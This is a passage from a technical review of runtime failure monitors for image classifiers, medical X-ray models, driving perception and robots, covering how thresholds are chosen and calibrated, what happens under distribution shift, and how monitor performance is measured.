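In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score rarely works for both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. CANARY's formula illustrates the difficulty. With w = 0.95, a piano with the highest possible confidence rank (c = 1) but a typicality (t) of only 0.1% would score −0.35. An ordinary truck with c = 60% and t = 50% would score −0.52, so CANARY would rank the piano as more trustworthy. A smaller w would correct this but also give distance more influence over the ranking of ordinary images, where confidence is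 the better guide.

Li and colleagues therefore use two scores, each with its own threshold. The monitor accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough, so high confidence cannot compensate for an unfamiliar input.

The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with softmax confidence as one score and various out-of-distribution scores as the other. The test images included CIFAR-100 images and unfamiliar ones. The "near" unfamiliar images were small photos of other objects, and the "far" ones included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives AURC as a percentage, with every accepted unfamiliar image counted as an error.

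| Out-of-distribution score | Near, alone | Near, with confidence | Far, alone | Far, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 20.3% | – | 36.8% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.1% | 19.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| ViM | 27.1% | 19.8% | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.0% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 35.5% |

The second score lowered AURC by at most 0.6 points for near images and by up to 4.7 points for far ones. This fits the mechanism above, since digits and textures probably lie far from the stored photos, while a photo of an unknown animal may lie close to stored photos of a known one.

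However, the columns for two scores are too optimistic. For each share of familiar images accepted, Li and colleagues choose the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate on the test images themselves. These pairs always include one that ignores the second score, so adding that score can never make the result worse.

In a smaller but fairer comparison, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation images, with CIFAR-10 photos as the unfamiliar inputs, and then tested those thresholds with handwritten digits in their place. The second score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a score from the classifier's outputs. The F1 score here combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly.

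| Thresholds chosen on | Confidence only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

When the thresholds were chosen on the validation images, the second score added 1.1 to 1.6 points. The two-score system lost 5.9 points when they were chosen on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image. An operator seldom knows what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive, so most of the potential benefit may be unattainable.

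### An added signal at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a signal calibrated at one site still helps at another. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on X-rays from that center, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The classifiers looked for 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were wrong.

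The added signal came from heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on a prediction. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrates on the chest:

concentration = share of the heatmap inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

A value of 1 means that the heatmap is no denser over the chest than elsewhere. The researchers used correct and wrong decisions from NIH to fit this signal's weight in a logistic regression, so it depends on past behaviour much as a profile does, even though it involves no comparison with stored examples.

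The table shows results for reported findings from one of the classifiers, a DenseNet-121. Confidence here is the distance between the classifier's score and its decision threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding heatmap concentration to a detector that already used confidence and the agreement between predictions for an image and its mirror image.

| Test site | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, heatmap concentration | Change from adding concentration |
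|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64.6% | 48.4% | +0.2 points |
| Stanford | 60.7% | 48.7% | −0.9 points |
| Hanoi | 68.5% | 61.8% | −2.3 points |

In Hanoi, heatmap concentration helped separate correct findings from wrong ones, but adding it still made the detector worse. At NIH, heatmaps more concentrated on the chest had been associated with slightly more errors, so the regression had learned a small negative weight for concentration. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer errors, so the weight had the wrong sign.

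Refitting the weights with labels from Hanoi gave a positive weight but no clear gain. The AUROC rose by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.4). For the other classifier, a vision transformer, adding heatmap concentration changed the AUROC by less than half a point at every site.

The reversal is probably due more to the mix of findings than to the heatmaps themselves. Within individual findings, concentration performed close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. But some findings have more concentrated heatmaps than others, and the classifier reported different findings at each site, with different error rates. Labels may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from the text of radiology reports, so some apparent errors there were probably correct findings that were missing from the reports.

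Confidence was a modest but useful signal at every site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet-121's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50.3%.

### When the data change

If a hospital starts using a new scanner or the weather changes around a camera, the classifier's activations can shift away from a stored profile even when its predictions remain correct.

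The two-neuron example from the start shows how this causes false alarms. The head gives "truck" the score (x + y)/2, the correct profile is (5, 1) and the incorrect profile is (2, 4). Suppose a new camera adds 3 to y. A truck that used to have the embedding (4, 1) now has (4, 4). The classifier still recognises the truck, with higher confidence than before. But the embedding is now 3.2 from the correct profile and 2.0 from the incorrect one, so the monitor flags the input.

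Chapagai and colleagues observed shifts of this kind. The DenseNet-121's heatmaps concentrated less on the chest at Stanford than at NIH for five of the six findings the team could compare. Such a shift shows that the data have changed, but not whether the predictions have become less reliable.

Changed data can also weaken every score at once. In Shin and Kim's tests of ViT-B/16, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 87.8% on ordinary ImageNet images and 68.4% on unusually hard photos. The best feature-based method, fDBD, reached 69.9% on the hard photos, so using stored training data recovered little of the loss.

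A developer can update a profile with examples from the new site, but someone has to label them. Without labels, the classifier's errors would enter the profile of correct behaviour. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using scarce local labels first to reset decision thresholds and recalibrate confidence, and then for heatmap checks.

### When the classifier is retrained

Retraining makes a profile of neuron values obsolete, because a neuron need not have the same role in the new network. In the two-neuron example, suppose a retrained classifier computes exactly the same class scores but has the two neurons in the opposite order. Its predictions and confidence don't change, since x + y equals y + x. The old profiles now give the wrong verdicts:

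| Image | Old embedding | New embedding | Distance to correct profile | Distance to incorrect profile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First truck | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 5.0 | 1.0 | Flag |
| Second truck | (6, 1) | (1, 6) | 6.4 | 2.2 | Flag |
| Ship classified as a truck | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 1.4 | 2.8 | Accept |

The monitor flags the two correct predictions and accepts the wrong one. Boxes, decision rules and maps into CLIP's space also depend on the order of the neurons. Rel-U does not, because it uses only the class probabilities. However, its weights become outdated if the new classifier confuses different pairs of classes than the old one did.

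Confidence needs no stored activations, but how well it works can depend on how the classifier was trained. When Li and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.8%. However, the AURC of confidence worsened from 20.2% to 25.8% on the test with unfamiliar images similar to the training images.

Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture and initial training but different final training. CANARY's best weight for confidence was 0.95 for the first version and 0.80 for the second. On ObjectNet, CANARY gained about one point over confidence with the second version and almost nothing with the first. A developer who replaces a classifier therefore has to rebuild the profiles, refit any weights, and test against confidence again to see whether the profiles are still worth keeping.

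## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed failures

An operator has to choose a threshold for the monitor's suspicion score. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more correct predictions. AUROC and AURC summarise performance across many thresholds, so neither can be used to choose one. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

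### When extra alarms are worth their cost

Suppose a classifier processes 100,000 inputs and errs on 3.3% of them, which gives 3,300 failures and 96,700 correct predictions. The operator is considering two thresholds for the same monitor.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% | 1,650 | 1,650 | 4,835 | 25% |
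| Low | 80% | 20% | 2,640 | 660 | 19,340 | 12% |

The low threshold catches 990 more failures and raises 14,505 more false alarms, or about 14.7 for each extra failure. It is therefore better only if a missed failure costs more than about 14.7 false alarms. (The cost of a missed failure here means the extra harm compared with a failure that the monitor catches.) For any two thresholds, the break-even ratio is

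(increase in a / increase in d) · (1−e)/e

where a is the false-alarm rate, d the detection rate and e the classifier's error rate. Here it is (0.15/0.30) × (0.967/0.033), or 14.7.

The same calculation shows when neither threshold is worth using. Having no monitor is best if a missed failure is less than 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than 117 times as bad, the operator should flag everything, which means not relying on the classifier at all.

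Now suppose the classifier errs on only 0.5% of inputs, while the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold stay the same. The high threshold catches 250 failures with 4,975 false alarms (4.8% precision), and the low threshold catches 400 with 19,900 (2.0% precision). Lowering the threshold now adds 99.5 false alarms for each extra failure caught, so a threshold that suited the old classifier may be much too low for a better one.

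### How the response sets the costs

If a person reviews every flagged prediction, a false alarm mainly takes up working time. At one minute per review, the high threshold in the first example requires 108 hours of work and the low threshold 366 hours. Using the low threshold instead of the high one adds about 16 minutes of review for each extra failure caught.

If flagged inputs go to a slower and better model, a false alarm does much less harm. In Hu and colleagues' results, CLIP correctly classified 89% of the images that ResNet18 got wrong, and it probably erred on about 0.9% of those that ResNet18 got right. As a rough estimate, if flagged images were typical of each group, the high threshold would correct about 1,470 errors and introduce about 40, while the low threshold would correct about 2,350 and introduce about 170. Nearly all the false alarms would be harmless apart from the computing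 time, which favours the low threshold.

False alarms can be very disruptive when the response to an alarm is a safe stop. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that stopped the car when an image had low contrast or the detections were implausible. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers added faults such as smoke or sun glare to the images.

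The monitor was much better at detecting errors in individual frames than at keeping the car safe and moving. It flagged 76% of the frames with detection errors and 9% of the others. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs had an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

The car lost so much driving time because a single alarm ended the run. Each run had up to 220 frames. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 89% of 220-frame runs would contain at least one. The operator of such a system should therefore set the false-alarm rate per journey instead of per frame.

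A false alarm can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. A network proposes landing zones from a low-resolution image, and the monitor checks each zone at full resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones, but it reduced the hazard at the places where the drone would actually land by only about a third, because rejecting a safe zone sometimes left the drone with a worse option.

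### What an "uncertain" verdict changes

The operator can use both thresholds and treat the inputs between them as "uncertain", the third verdict that Wu and colleagues' box monitor also gives. The first example then has three groups:

| Verdict | Inputs | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 6,485 | 1,650 | 25% |
| Uncertain | 15,495 | 990 | 6.4% |
| Accept | 78,020 | 660 | 0.8% |

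A third verdict helps only if it leads to a different response. For example, the operator could send rejected predictions to a person and uncertain ones to a slower model. If the slower model cost a tenth as much as a human review and corrected every failure, checking the uncertain group would be worthwhile once a missed failure cost more than about 1.5 human reviews, compared with 14.7 if a person checked the group.

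Evaluations should report the uncertain group separately. The same monitor has a detection rate of 50% if "uncertain" counts as "accept" and 80% if it counts as "reject".

### Fixing the false-alarm rate

Developers often don't know the costs, so they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and set the threshold to match it. A method called conformal prediction does this with held-out examples that the classifier got right:

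1. Compute the suspicion scores of n correct predictions and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any new input with a higher score.

With 99 examples and a target of 10%, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this rule to robots, using the highest score from each successful run.

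The rule works because a new correct prediction is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the ranking, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration examples. Its chance of ranking above the k-th lowest score is therefore at most (n+1−k)/(n+1), and step 2 keeps this at or below α.

A target of 10% requires at least nine examples. With nine, k is 9, so the threshold is the highest score, and a new correct prediction has a one in ten chance of exceeding it. With eight, k is still 9, but there is no ninth score. Using the highest score as the threshold would give a chance of one in nine, or 11%, so the monitor can meet its target only by never flagging anything. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a target of 5% and 99 for 1%.

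In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) faced this limit with recorded runs of real robots. They had only five calibration runs, too few for their 10% target, so they used a 50% target and reported no false-alarm rate for the recorded runs.

The "+1" in the formula matters when n is small. With 20 examples and a target of 10%, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th lowest score, for an expected false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the 18th lowest score and the expected rate would be 14.3%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another robot monitor, uses the uncorrected version and so calls its false-alarm level approximate.

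Even the corrected rule guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine examples, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all come from the lowest 80% of scores, in which case the monitor will flag more than 20% of correct predictions. With 99 examples, the chance of such a high rate is below 1%.

The calibration examples must not be the ones used to build the profile. If a developer calibrated a box monitor on the examples that define its boxes, every example would lie inside a box, and the threshold would be too strict for new inputs.

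### Limiting missed failures

The rule for false alarms doesn't use any examples of failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures the monitor will miss. A monitor that assigned scores at random could meet a 10% false-alarm target exactly, but it would catch only 10% of failures.

To limit missed failures, a developer can apply the same rule to the scores of known failures. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, did the equivalent for fire alarms, where a miss is an image with fire or smoke that raises no alarm. Sandireddy set the threshold using half of the fire and smoke images in a 4,306-image test set and checked it on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the average miss rate met targets of 10%, 5% and 1% for two detectors.

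The false-alarm rate rose steeply as the miss target became stricter. At a target of 5%, it was between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and scoring method. At 1%, it was between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some images with a tiny fire or a faint plume scored 0, so no useful threshold could catch them.

The detectors also met the target only across all fire and smoke images together. At a miss target of 5%, they missed more than 8% of the images with smoke but no fire. A classifier's monitor could likewise meet its overall target while missing most of the failures in one class.

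For a classifier, the difficulty is finding enough failures. A target miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 failures. At an error rate of 3.3%, a developer would have to label about 3,000 inputs to find 99 failures, but only about 102 to find 99 correct predictions.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary language into logical formulas. It limits a different quantity, the share of all inputs whose translations are wrong but accepted. The threshold may accept at most K wrong translations among n calibration examples, where (K+1)/(n+1) must not exceed the target. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, K is 4. With too few examples to meet the target, the system rejects every input, whereas the rule for false alarms would accept every input.

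A developer can also set both limits at once. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, looked for thresholds that satisfy

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

The monitor has to detect a robot's failure before it happens. β is the lowest acceptable detection rate, and δ is the accepted risk that the threshold breaks one of the limits. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other monitors.

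### Calibration after the data change

All these guarantees depend on new inputs resembling the calibration examples. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs. For the other monitors, it held in at most 21%.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges the same assumption for its robot monitor. It still takes the threshold for new tasks from familiar ones, because examples of the new tasks are not available in advance.

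An operator who learns afterwards which predictions were right can keep adjusting the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues adjust theirs after every successful robot run. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, they raise the threshold by 0.045 after a false alarm and lower it by 0.005 after a successful run without one. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs causes an alarm.

In simulations with changing light, objects and cameras, the false-alarm rate averaged between 8.2% and 8.9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together.

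The adjustment has to ignore failed runs. When Jadhav and colleagues also raised the threshold after correct alarms, it rose so high that the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, down from 94%. For a classifier, the operator would also need labels for some accepted predictions, because reviewing only flagged predictions would find the false alarms but not the correct predictions that passed.

Adjusting the threshold cannot improve how well a monitor's scores separate failures from correct behaviour. When the task or robot software changed, the original monitor's average AUROC on real robots fell from 62% to 54%, close to chance. An operator could still hold false alarms at 10%, but the monitor would catch few failures.

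### How little a few failures prove

A detection rate measured on only a few failures is very uncertain. Hu and colleagues tested their concept profiles on about four errors per class. If a monitor detects three of four errors, its measured detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

To find the lower end, let p be the true detection rate. The chance of detecting at least three of four failures is

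4p³(1−p) + p⁴

Suppose a monitor catches three of four failures, and its chance of catching each one is p, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least three is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which equals 2.5% when p is about 19%. At the upper end, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − p⁴, which equals 2.5% when p is about 99%. The result could therefore plausibly come from a monitor that misses most failures or from one that catches nearly all of them.

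The confidence interval for a monitor's detection rate narrows slowly as the number of failures grows. Detecting 30 of 40 failures gives a range of about 59% to 87%, and detecting 300 of 400 gives about 70% to 79%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects more than 95% of failures, a developer would need to test it on 59 failures with no misses. Collecting 59 failures takes about 1,800 labelled inputs if the classifier's error rate is 3.3%, and about 11,800 if it is 0.5%.

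### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

An operator may have plenty of labelled data but none from the conditions that will cause trouble. Dang and colleagues tested how to choose a threshold in this situation. They used 24 monitors, applying four kinds of monitor to two networks for each of three image datasets. The four kinds were softmax confidence, the energy score (also computed from the class scores), Mahalanobis distance and Henzinger and colleagues' boxes.

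They tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from unknown classes, three were changes to the image (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three were adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different sets of images:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test;
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats;
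- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

The study first chose thresholds using F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every test image. It then tried two alternatives. One was F1 calculated after repeating examples of the rarer outcome, so that failures and correct predictions were more balanced. The other was the g-mean, √(d · (1−a)), where d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The g-mean does not depend on the classifier's error rate. Applying both alternatives to the 864 experiments gave 1,728 results.

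Dang and colleagues got the best results when they chose thresholds using examples of the actual threat. Without such examples, the best choice was to use ordinary images alone and maximise the g-mean. Adding examples of the other eight threats lowered g-mean scores in the test and made no clear difference to F1, even when they used balanced F1 to choose the threshold. Once those eight were included, adding the actual threat made no significant difference.

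A detailed example, in which Mahalanobis distance is used to monitor a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images under FGSM attacks, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Only the threshold changes between rows, so the AUROC is 84.8% in all of them.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Measure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary and FGSM | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
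| Ordinary and other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary and FGSM | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

When the threshold was set using the g-mean, adding the other threats lowered the detection rate from 90.9% to 61.3%. Dang and colleagues explain that the classifier is right about some very unusual-looking images in this mixture. Using the g-mean then leads to a high threshold, so that these images are not rejected.

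Precision in this example was between 42% and 57%, but judging from these figures, about a quarter of the test images were failures. If the classifier failed on 3.3% of images, the threshold chosen with the g-mean on ordinary images would have a precision of only 9%.

None of these measures takes into account how bad each kind of error is for the operator. In the first example, the g-mean is 0.69 for the high threshold and 0.80 for the low one, so it favours the low one. Plain F1 is 0.34 and 0.21, so it favours the high one. Repeating the failures until there is one for every two correct predictions changes F1 to 0.63 and 0.73, which favours the low one. The right choice depends on whether a missed failure is more than 14.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who can estimate the harm from each kind of error should choose the threshold that minimises the total.

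The study compares the four sets of images mainly by their average ranks, so it shows which approach tends to perform best but not by how much. It also did not test any monitor with a profile of incorrect behaviour.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that keep the benefits and costs of a monitor separate. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is how much useful operation the system loses. In the simplest case, every failure is equally harmful and so is every false alarm. The measures are then shares of all inputs:

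- safety gain = d · e
- residual hazard = (1−d) · e
- availability cost = a · (1−e)

In the first example, the high threshold has a safety gain of 1.65%, a residual hazard of 1.65% and an availability cost of 4.8%. With the low threshold, these become 2.64%, 0.66% and 19.3%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the error rate.

Dario and colleagues used these measures for their runway detector, which made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. They combined a box monitor with one that checked whether the aircraft was in the expected position for landing and another that checked simple image properties such as brightness. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

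| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they flagged 41% of all images. Flagging that many images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the box monitor clearly did better than chance.

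However, the box monitor missed most errors on badly damaged images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The monitor of image properties caught them all, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

### A fuzzy-logic monitor for driving

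*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses the same three measures for a monitor that learns from driving conditions instead of neuron values. The monitor checks a network that detects objects in camera images. Its eight inputs include weather, road type, time of day and image brightness.

The monitor sorts these conditions into groups, each with an average p. In fuzzy logic, an input can belong to a group partially. For conditions o, the degree of membership is

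1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

where σ measures the spread of the group. The degree is 1 at the group's average and 0.5 at a distance of σ. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the network will miss an object. A person can read the conditions of each group, such as "overcast, city street, daytime".

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from a driving dataset and set aside 2,626 for testing. The monitor formed ten groups and predicted failures in two of them. The researchers excluded those two groups' conditions from the system's permitted use and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of the test images. The table compares the monitor with three standard classifiers trained on the same data and with random verdicts.

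| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 51% | 49% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 47% | 45% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy logic | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 4% | 3% |

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate in every row, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. The four trained monitors agree if there were 2,291 test images with 1,088 failures, and Salvi and colleagues divided some rows by 2,626 instead. The last two columns rest on this reconstruction. (The random row fits 1,040 failures.)

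On these figures, none of the monitors clearly beat chance. The fuzzy monitor flagged 84 images, of which 46 were failures. A random choice of 84 would have contained about 40 failures. The monitor's availability cost is low only because it rarely raises an alarm.

A second test counted only hazardous failures, in which the classifier missed a stopped car ahead. There were apparently 13 of these. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, so its safety gain was 0, with a residual hazard of 0.5% and an availability cost of 3.2%. Because there were so few failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 0% to about 25%. The neural-network monitor caught 11 of the 13, but its availability cost was 77%, which in a real car would mean constantly asking the driver to take over.

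Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than the others while maintaining availability. They say its safety gain was low because unreliable conditions had been excluded, which left little room for improvement. But the network still missed objects in almost half of the remaining images, so a better monitor would have had many failures to catch.
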